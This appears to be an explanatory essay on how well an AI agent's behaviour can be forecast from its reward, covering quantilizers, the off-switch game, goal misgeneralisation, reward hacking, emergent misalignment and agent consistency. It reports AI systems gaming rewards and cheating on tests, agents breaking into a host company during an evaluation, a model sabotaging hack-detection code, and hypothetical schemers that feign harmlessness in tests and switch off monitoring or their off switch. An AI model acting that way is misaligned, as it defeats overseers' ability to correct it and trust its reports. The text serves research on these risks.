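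The entropy term also determines how the agent chooses among tied routes in the grid. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the agent maximises the randomness of whole trajectories, not just of the next move. At a low temperature, it therefore takes each of the 70 shortest routes with nearly equal probability. In the top row, one cell short of the corner, one shortest route goes right and four go down, so the agent moves down 80% of the time. Its exact route is as hard to predict as it could be, but the observer can forecast that it will cross the centre in 51% of runs. She couldn't make that forecast for a maximiser, because the reward doesn't determine how a maximiser breaks ties.

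The tiny bonus that fixed a maximiser's route has little effect here. At a temperature of 0.1, the favoured route is at most $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times as likely as any other shortest route, so its probability is at most about 3%. The designer would have to lower the temperature to about 0.002 to be sure of raising that probability above 99%.

Randomness can help when conditions change. Suppose a wall appears in the centre cell after training, and an agent that tries to enter it stays where it is. An agent that always moves down from the cell above the centre will be stuck there forever. The entropy-regularised agent moves down from that cell 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, so it gets past after an average of 1.5 wasted moves. Haarnoja and colleagues describe this kind of training as an attempt to learn "all of the ways of performing the task", which gives an agent more ways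 to recover. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that entropy-regularised training solves certain problems in which rewards and the environment's responses may be disturbed, though the proof doesn't cover every change an agent might meet.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward is *sparse* if the agent rarely receives any, like the booking agent's reward of 1 for a valid ticket within budget. It is *dense* if the agent receives some on most steps. A dense reward leaves an agent less freedom only if it favours some routes over others.

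| Reward in the grid | Best routes |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the goal, with no step cost and no discounting | Every route that arrives, however long |
| −1 per step | 70 |
| −1 per step, with a potential-based bonus | The same 70 |
| −1 per step, but −0.99 along one chosen route | 1 |
| −1 per step, plus 3 for each step towards the goal | None that arrives |

With the sparse reward in the first row, the observer can predict that the agent will arrive, but not when. Discounting would make the agent prefer to arrive early, so it would again choose among the 70 shortest routes. The potential-based bonus gives feedback at every step but rules out none of these routes.

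A sparse reward leaves an agent the most room to adapt. If a booking agent is rewarded only for finding a valid ticket, it can still earn its full reward elsewhere when an airline's site goes down. Suppose the designer adds a small reward for every fare the agent opens on the airline's own site, to encourage careful comparison. The agent's ordinary runs may become easier to forecast, since an observer knows where it will look. But the agent still gains by opening fares on that site when none of them are suitable.

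Sparse rewards can make an agent's behaviour harder to predict. An agent that rarely succeeds during training gets little information about what works, so its habits may depend on which successes it happened to reach first.

### Learning within a run

An agent can adapt without any change to its policy or parameters. For example, it can act differently in the afternoon because of what it found in the morning.

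Suppose the single gap in the earlier wall is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent can tell whether a cell is open only from the cell next to it. Within one run, the agent crosses the grid many times from the same corner, and the gap stays where it is. On the first crossing, the best opening move is down, because that takes the agent to the cell just above the possible left-hand gap. If the gap is there, the agent goes through it; otherwise, it goes right along the second row and through the gap at the right end. Both routes take 8 steps, so checking the left end first adds no steps.

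An observer can predict with certainty that the agent's first move will be down, but has only a 50% chance of predicting the second. On the next crossing, the agent knows where the gap is. If the gap is on the right, four of the five shortest routes start with a move right, so the agent may no longer start by moving down. To predict its moves, the observer needs to know what the agent has seen as well as its reward and policy. A tester who wiped the agent's memory before each crossing would see it move down first every time, and would never see how it behaves once it knows the grid.

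What an agent learns can also depend on how it spends its time. *Reward Is Not Enough* considers how to design the brain of a songbird that learns to sing by trial and error during its life. The obvious approach is to give the bird more reward the better its song sounds. But that reward also affects how the bird divides its time between practising and foraging. A beginner gets the least reward from singing, although it needs the practice most. To forecast how well the bird will sing next month, we would have to predict how much it will practise until then.

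### Agents that settle for less than the best

A *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected reward reaches some threshold. In the grid, a satisficer with a threshold of −10 can take any of the 70 shortest routes or any of 1,540 routes of 10 steps, including ones that double back. The observer can now predict only that it will take 8 or 10 steps. If every acceptable route is equally likely, her chance of naming the right route falls to 1 in 1,610.

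However, a satisficer may be easier to predict when conditions change. If a shortcut opens, a maximiser has to take it, while a satisficer can keep to its old route because that is still good enough. An observer who knows the satisficer's habits can therefore rely on them for longer, provided the agent has no other reason to change them.

Satisficers, which look for strategies good enough to meet a threshold rather than the best ones, also seem less likely to find extraordinary strategies, according to *New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But the threshold doesn't rule out extraordinary strategies, because they may meet it too. The post also raises the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that can be an effective way to meet its threshold.

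*Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, avoid this by also taking account of how common each option is. To book a trip, a quantilizer would:

1. Start from a base distribution $D$, such as how often human travel clerks would follow each possible plan.
2. Rank the plans by expected reward.
3. Choose at random among the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, keeping the plans' relative frequencies.

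Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the two extremes. With $q=1$, the agent simply imitates the clerks, and as $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser among the plans that clerks might use. In between, no plan can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the clerks. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

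$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected cost is at most 10 times the clerks' cost, and with $q=0.01$, at most 100 times.

This makes it possible to forecast side effects the designer never thought of. Suppose clerks pass a traveller's passport number to a third party in 1 booking out of 10,000. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ will do so in at most 1 out of 1,000, even if the disclosure raises its reward, whereas a maximiser might do it every time. The same tenfold limit applies to building a maximiser, which clerks hardly ever do. But the quantilizer's exact plan can be harder to predict than a maximiser's, because it is designed to choose at random.

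The bound is much weaker for an agent that makes many separate choices. If it quantilizes each of 20 steps with $q=0.1$, a harmful trajectory could become up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as it was for the clerks, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the agent instead chooses one whole plan at the start, the factor stays at 10. According to MIRI's post, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected reward.

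The cost bound also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the task well. Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the stated reward may overestimate a plan's value but can underestimate it only to a limited extent. Otherwise, imitating people or maximising the stated reward may give a better guarantee.

He tested quantilizers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a stated reward that left out part of what he wanted. The quantilizers outperformed a reward-maximising agent on all three. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

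### Agents unsure of their objective

Another design gives the agent a fixed aim, to do what a person wants, but leaves it unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Acting is worth $U$ to the human, switching off is worth 0, and the robot knows only a probability distribution for $U$. If $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the advantage of asking over the better alternative is

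$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

Suppose a booking agent thinks a fare is worth 10 to the traveller with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Buying it at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. If the traveller always makes the right decision, asking her is worth 7, because she will turn down the bad fares. If she makes a mistake with probability $e$, asking is worth $7-10e$, so the agent should ask only if $e$ is below 0.3. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should ask exactly when the traveller is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

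So if there is any chance that she would wrongly refuse, an agent that is certain the fare is good will buy it without asking her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when people have limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

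The agent's uncertainty about its reward affects its behaviour only if it can learn something from the human's decision. A shutdown caused by lightning, for example, gives the agent no information about what the human wants. An agent that can't learn more about its reward acts exactly as if it were certain that its reward was the average of the possibilities.

An observer can forecast that an uncertain agent will usually ask a competent person before acting. To predict what it will do with a particular fare, the observer also has to know how sure the agent is, which changes as it learns. After a hundred bookings for the same traveller, the agent may be 99% sure of her tastes. In the example above, it will then ask only if the traveller makes mistakes less than 1% of the time. Its aim hasn't changed, but an observer who relies on its first month of bookings will overestimate how often it asks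 now.

A designer could keep the agent asking by making it less sure than its evidence justifies. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes usefulness among its requirements, along with people being able to turn the agent off safely. Under these requirements, the agent neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and otherwise pursues its objectives effectively.

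The original game also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the agent has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Asking may also not be the best choice when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent may then have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose half of all fares are refundable and half of all trips are certain to go ahead. Only the agent can see whether a fare is refundable, and only the traveller knows whether the trip is certain. A refundable fare is worth 3 either way. A non-refundable one is worth 5 if the trip is certain and −5 if it isn't.

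If the agent asks about every fare, a traveller whose trip is uncertain expects the fares to be worth −1 on average and refuses them all, including the refundable ones. The average result is 2. If the agent buys refundable fares without asking and asks only about the others, the average rises to 2.75. If the agent could tell her which kind of fare it had found, it would lose nothing by asking every time.

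## Does the training reward reveal what a trained system will tend to do?

The training reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but it doesn't determine the trained system's tendencies, because systems with different tendencies can earn the same reward in training and then behave differently elsewhere. The policy that training produces isn't necessarily the one that would earn the most reward. It also usually stays in use after the rewards stop. For example, a booking agent that serves real travellers gets no score for the tickets it books.

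### What a reward does to a policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters after the agent has tried something. In one of the simplest methods, the adjustment after a run is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $R$ is the run's total reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. The sum points in the direction that makes the run's actions more likely, and the reward determines how far the parameters move that way. Training on a well-rewarded run therefore reinforces every action the agent took in it, including those that contributed nothing to the reward. This works even if the policy doesn't represent or observe the reward.

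In 2022, Alex Turner, who was first author on the power-seeking theorem, used this mechanism to argue against the common assumption that trained agents will pursue reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, and these are mostly about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to do so again, but nothing in its training so far has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about tidying up, it has a reason not to press the button, because it could end up pressing the button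 instead of tidying.

Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with a reward-maximising policy, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward, so this selection doesn't show that an agent will pursue reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that pursues reward. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly pursue other things.

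Critics have a good reply to the argument about red objects: reward and task rarely coincide perfectly. Suppose the program that grades bookings wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. An agent that simply books good tickets earns the reward 95% of the time, while one that works out what the grader will accept could earn it every time. Training favours the second agent even without a reward button, because the second agent can earn more on ordinary tasks. How strongly training favours it depends on how often reward and task differ, and on whether training first produces habits that are easier to learn and earn nearly as much.

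An agent can also learn to track reward while it acts. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network without memory learns to pull that lever, and keeps pulling it if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network that remembers its past rewards, and was trained while the reward sometimes switched levers, will pull the wrong lever a few times and then switch, even though its parameters no longer change. In 2023 Turner limited his claim to a family of methods that adjust the policy directly, without planning with a model of the world. But one of those methods can train the second network, so an observer can't tell from the method's name which kind of agent it produced.

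Language models complicate the argument further, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner had not analysed that case in 2022. He has since accepted that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, expects various forms of reward-seeking but agrees with Turner that trained systems don't seek reward by definition. Forecasters therefore have to test the hypothesis that a system will seek reward against other hypotheses.

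### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that varied in almost every way, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

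A success rate alone could have wrongly suggested that the agent was looking for coins and often failing. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes with a jump, collected 55.50% by running into coins on the way. They think it plausible that the difference of 3.63 percentage points came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the final wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

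*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains formally why the reward couldn't prevent this. It calls a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in all the training conditions. Training can then produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, even though the reward was always correct. More levels of the same kind wouldn't help, because "get the coin" and "go right" would earn the same reward on those too.

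"Reach the end wall" would also have fitted the training reward. To distinguish it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. If those cases are independent and the true rate of stopping at the wall were above about 2.6%, the chance of seeing no stops would be less than 5%. The *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy, learned a different substitute for the coin from the same reward. It gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

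Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which behaviour would be correct in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Someone who knew only the reward could hardly have done better than to forecast a 50% chance of the gem, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. Someone who had seen the trials could forecast 89% and expect a score of about 0.10, as long as the rate held.

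Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to recognise than the intended goal, or that turn up more often than the reward. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training, chests outnumbered keys two to one, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the ratio was reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Their expectation helps an observer list candidate goals, but they leave open which ones an agent is most likely to learn.

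More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour when the coin was moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to teach an agent to find coins anywhere. But agents need more variety in some environments than in others. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents continued to rely on location until Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

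Language models can pick up substitutes in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained with a reward that was correct but confounded with the answer's position. The training data contained no factual or logical errors, but the training still shifted the models' behaviour on data they had never trained on. It also made the answers they selected diverge from the answers they reasoned towards. Further training without the confound reversed the shift, but unevenly.

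### Different motivations, identical records

In CoinRun, the substitute goals are simple features of the screen. A more capable agent might earn the same reward for reasons that later lead to much larger differences in behaviour. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model* in 2025 for reasoning about such cases. It treats a trained system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are pieces of processing that drive its actions. Researchers can use the model to work out which patterns act during training in ways that cause training to keep them, since those are the patterns that influence the system's behaviour once people use it.

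A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several kinds of pattern that do equally well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* aim to be selected, or aim for something closely tied to selection, such as reward. *Schemers* seek long-term power for some other purpose, and earn reward because that gets them deployed. *Kludges* are bundles of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as pleasing the user or writing the expected answers into a program. All of them would cheat in training whenever cheating earned reward.

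Suppose a training program scores a booking agent by checking whether a confirmation email has arrived in a mailbox that the agent can also write to. Each motivation leads the agent to forge the email. A travel office then deploys the agent, but it doesn't check the mailbox and has carelessly given the agent control of the agent's own monitoring.

| Motivation | In training | At the travel office |
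|---|---|---|
| A high score | Forges the email | Looks for whatever now counts as a score, such as customer ratings |
| Long-term power | Forges the email | May switch off the monitoring |
| A bundle of habits | Forges the email | Still forges the email, although nobody checks it |

An observer can turn this into a forecast if she is willing to put numbers on the motivations. Say she gives 20% to the high score, 5% to long-term power and 75% to habits, and thinks these would lead the agent to switch off the monitoring with probability 10%, 60% and 0.1% respectively. Her forecast is then

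$$0.2\times0.1+0.05\times0.6+0.75\times0.001\approx 5\%$$

Watching 10,000 more training runs wouldn't change her forecast, because all the motivations lead to the same forged emails in training. A test in which they lead to different behavior could change it a great deal. Suppose she removes the checker, and expects an agent acting from habit to forge the email anyway 90% of the time and agents with the other motivations to forge it 5% of the time. If the agent forges the email, her forecast of sabotage falls to about 0.5%.

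However, this assumes that the agent doesn't know why she removed the checker. A schemer that recognised the test could forge the email to pass as a harmless bundle of habits. If she thinks a schemer would also forge it 90% of the time, the same result lowers her forecast only to about 4%. Her original percentages were also guesses, since the argument that these motivations would be selected equally doesn't show how common each one is.

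According to the follow-up, the model is quite predictive in the short and medium term but leaves out what an agent concludes by reflecting on its own aims, which might turn out to be the dominant influence. Motivations may also change during deployment, particularly if agents gain better memory and communicate more with each other. People's motives depend heavily on culture as well as on what evolution selected, and the author expects something similar for AI systems. Even a correct account of an agent's motives at the end of training would then gradually go out of date.

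### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that the designers didn't intend. Observers can expect it with some confidence because if a trick earns the reward more reliably than honest attempts do, and the agent ever tries it, training tends to make it common. Suppose honest attempts at a task earn the reward 60% of the time and a trick earns it every time. In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies the odds of using the trick by the ratio of these rates, 1/0.6. An agent that starts by using the trick once in 10,000 runs will then use it in about half of its runs after 18 rounds and in 99.8% after 30.

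The same model shows why the form of the hack is hard to foresee. Suppose there are ten tricks that are equally rare at first and earn the same reward. Chance determines which one the agent tries first, and that one gets a head start. Once it dominates, training does not favor switching to another, because the others earn no more reward. An observer who knew of all ten could therefore be nearly certain of a hack while giving each trick only a 10% chance. In practice, designers remove the tricks they think of, so most of the remaining ones are tricks nobody foresaw.

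In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published reports on the incident in August. METR judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A model that hacks a task may not be seeking reward. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cheated on software tests, Järviniemi called it a real-life example of reward-seeking. But Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into a program, from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly all observed hacking is the first kind. Even a model that writes "I should do this to get a higher reward" in its reasoning may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

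A competent reward-seeker and a bundle of habits tuned to the training tasks would cheat in the same way on a coding test, but they would probably act differently when new ways of getting reward become available. The follow-up on the behavioral selection model points out that the reward-seeker has an incentive to find them. The bundle of habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy without precedent in the training tasks.

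### Narrow training, broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the task. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

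The controls suggest that insecure code alone wasn't the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users in the examples had requested for a computer security class. An observer who looked only at the code would have made the same forecast for the class examples as for the deceptive ones, and one of those forecasts would have been wrong.

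Few people seem to have expected the result. Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising.

Anthropic found a similar effect with reward hacking itself. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on separate tests of misalignment rose sharply. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats,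 but it still misbehaved on some agentic tasks.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers changed only how the training prompts described the cheating. When the prompts described it as acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Both versions had the same reward and the same tricks. Someone who knew only the reward and the rate of cheating couldn't have told which version had produced the much more dangerous model. The 12% figure isn't an estimate for models in ordinary use, however, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks.

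Later studies found that such side effects are common but irregular. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured risk in models fine-tuned on tasks that weren't necessarily harmful. In many risk categories, the fine-tuned models were riskier on average than the originals, but in the copyright category, both Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it became safer.

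Some of the irregularity may come from the original model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity before any narrow training, as it read the evaluation questions. From these recordings they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after the training. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for runs that learned the narrow task equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but found no strong examples. If that holds more generally, the original model is a better guide to the wider misalignment than the learning schedule is.

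### Forecasts made from the training data

Engineers would like to know about such effects before they pay for the training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict them from the data and the untrained model. They used datasets that looked harmless but gave a model a preference for something the data never mentioned, such as pandas. They searched the data for keywords and asked GPT-4o to judge its content, but neither method found anything.

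Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original model on each training example and record its internal state at the last word fragment.
2. Average these records to get a single list of numbers, $h$, that summarises the dataset.
3. Ask the original model a test question, such as "What is your favourite animal?", while adding $\alpha h$ to its internal state. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect.

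The answers serve as a forecast of how the model would respond after training on the data. On one graphics processor, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for the actual training. The results for four preferences were mixed:

| Share of answers that name | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
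| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York had the wrong direction. On average, the forecasts missed by 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for a prediction of no change.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often the model would respond unsafely to attack-style prompts. Across four harmless-looking or code datasets, the forecasts were off by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. Training on *secure* code raised the rate from 40.75% to 47.85%, more than training on insecure code did. Even these comparisons overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast would have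 to choose the strength, $\alpha$, before knowing how the training turned out. This choice matters. In one test with Reagan, the forecast rose to about 20% at a strength of 2 but fell sharply at 3, as the model began to produce nonsense. Still, the method detected something about pandas and Reagan that reading the data had not revealed.

A forecaster can also predict only whether a problem will appear, not how large it will be. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, for up to 8,704 combinations. For each one, a forecaster estimates the probability that the training will significantly increase that failure compared with the original model. The paper's own forecaster does well above chance without running the model, and its forecasts can help engineers choose training data. Predicting whether a failure will increase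 is easier than predicting the 98.4% figure for Reagan, but it doesn't distinguish that result from a small, statistically significant increase.

Forecasting how one trained tendency spills over into others seems harder. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 predicted these spillovers from descriptions of the experiments and definitions of the tests, without seeing the results. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results, which accounts for roughly 12% of the variation. It did about as well using open-ended intuition as using the best specific theory the researchers supplied. Forecasts based on the theory that spillovers follow the correlations between human personality traits had a correlation of 0.32.

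Experiments on other models gave better predictions than any of Claude's forecasts. The researchers fine-tuned one model and used the side effects to predict another's, or prompted a model to show one tendency and recorded which others changed with it. Claude may have done worse partly because it made a single set of forecasts for all the models, although side effects differ between models. For now, a trial run on a different model is a better guide to how training will change a model's tendencies than a capable forecaster's reading of the training plan.

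## Do today's agents behave the same way twice?

Often they don't. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps, and may succeed the first time and fail the second. This limits how well anyone can forecast a single run.

### Why repeated runs differ

The most familiar cause is sampling, since the software picks each word fragment of a language model's output at random. A lower temperature makes the most likely choices even more likely, as it does for the entropy-regularised agent. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment, so we might expect every run to be identical.

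Runs can still differ because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ comes to 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ comes to 0.6. A language model adds a huge number of rounded values, and the order of the additions can depend on how the processor schedules its work and how many other requests the server is handling. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the causes of variation that remain at temperature zero. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely fragments gets the higher probability.

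The agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A fare may sell out, or a website may change its layout. Even a simulated test can vary, because a language model often plays the customer and may word its replies differently each time.

Small differences can grow, because an agent's later choices depend on what it has already written and seen. Suppose two runs have a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging at each word fragment the agent generates. The chance that they are still identical is 37% after 1,000 fragments and 0.7% after 5,000. Many such differences are harmless, since two wordings of the same search may bring up the same fares. But if the agent opens an airline's site in one run and a reseller's in the other, it has different information in each run from then on.

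Whether the runs keep drifting apart depends on how well the agent corrects itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that variance usually builds up over a run unless something corrects it. Suppose each step adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. After 100 steps without correction, the total error has a variance of $100\sigma^2$. If the agent halves its accumulated error before each new step, the variance never rises above $\tfrac43\sigma^2$. The friend driving to the airport does something similar when he makes up for a wrong turn. An agent can't do this for an action it can't undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

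### Five attempts at every task

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much repeated runs of the same task differ for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which the agent answers using the live internet, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The 26 exclude 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, in which other researchers had found errors.

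The team set the temperature to zero wherever it could. It couldn't do this for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so it ran them on their providers' default settings. Some of their variation may therefore come from ordinary sampling, so comparing their consistency with that of the other models isn't quite fair.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, it is

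$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

The formula comes from the variance $p(1-p)$ of a result that is either success or failure, which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)=(2p-1)^2$. With three successes in five, $\hat p=0.6$ and the score is $(1.2-1)^2=0.04$.

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | Chance that two runs agree | Best expected Brier score |
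|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 68% | 0.16 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 52% | 0.24 |

The last two columns are calculated as if the observed share of successes were the agent's true success rate. The Brier score is the best a forecaster can expect if she knows this rate but nothing about the particular run. Five failures count as perfectly consistent, just as five successes do.

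Using only five runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has a true consistency of 0, but it will average 0.2 on this measure because five runs often produce lopsided results by chance.

A user who relies on an agent wants it to succeed every time. *Pass^k* measures this as the probability that all $k$ attempts at the same task succeed, whereas *pass@k* is the probability that at least one does. These metrics can distinguish agents that have the same ordinary success rate. For example, two agents might each succeed in 60% of runs, but one always solves the same 60% of the tasks, while the other has a 60% chance on every attempt at every task. For the first agent, pass^5 and pass@5 are both 60%. For the second, pass^5 is $0.6^5$, or about 8%, and pass@5 is $1-0.4^5$, or about 99%.

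To estimate pass^k from $c$ successes in $n$ runs, a tester can work out what share of all groups of $k$ runs contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Three successes in five give 3/10 for two attempts and 1/10 for three.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, so pass@k was much higher than pass^k. Newer models didn't reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. On the hardest GAIA questions, some models became more consistent, probably because they failed every time.

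### The same kinds of action in a different order

Two successful runs can follow different paths. The study compares paths by how often each type of action occurs and, separately, by the order of the actions. Suppose a booking agent searches, opens a fare, checks the luggage rules and pays. In a second run, it checks the luggage rules before opening the fare. Both runs contain the same actions, so the frequency measure gives a perfect 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order measure gives 0.5.

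Agents scored substantially higher on frequency than on order, meaning they tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different sequence. By definition, two runs with the same sequence must also have the same frequencies, and the frequency score can never be lower than the order score, so only the size of the gap is informative. A large gap suggests that "the agent will check the luggage rules at some point" is a much safer prediction than "it will check them next".

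Resource use also varied between runs. The study's *resource consistency* metric is based on the standard deviation of quantities such as time, money and the number of tool calls, each divided by its average. Resource use was especially erratic on GAIA, and for most models it became less predictable as the tasks got harder. Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on the hard questions.

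### Rephrased requests and broken tools

Users rarely word a request the same way twice. To test the effect of wording, the team had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The score was the agent's success rate on the new versions divided by its rate on the originals, capped at 1.

Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of actions, however the customer phrases it, whereas a small misreading of a research question can lead the agent to run a different search.

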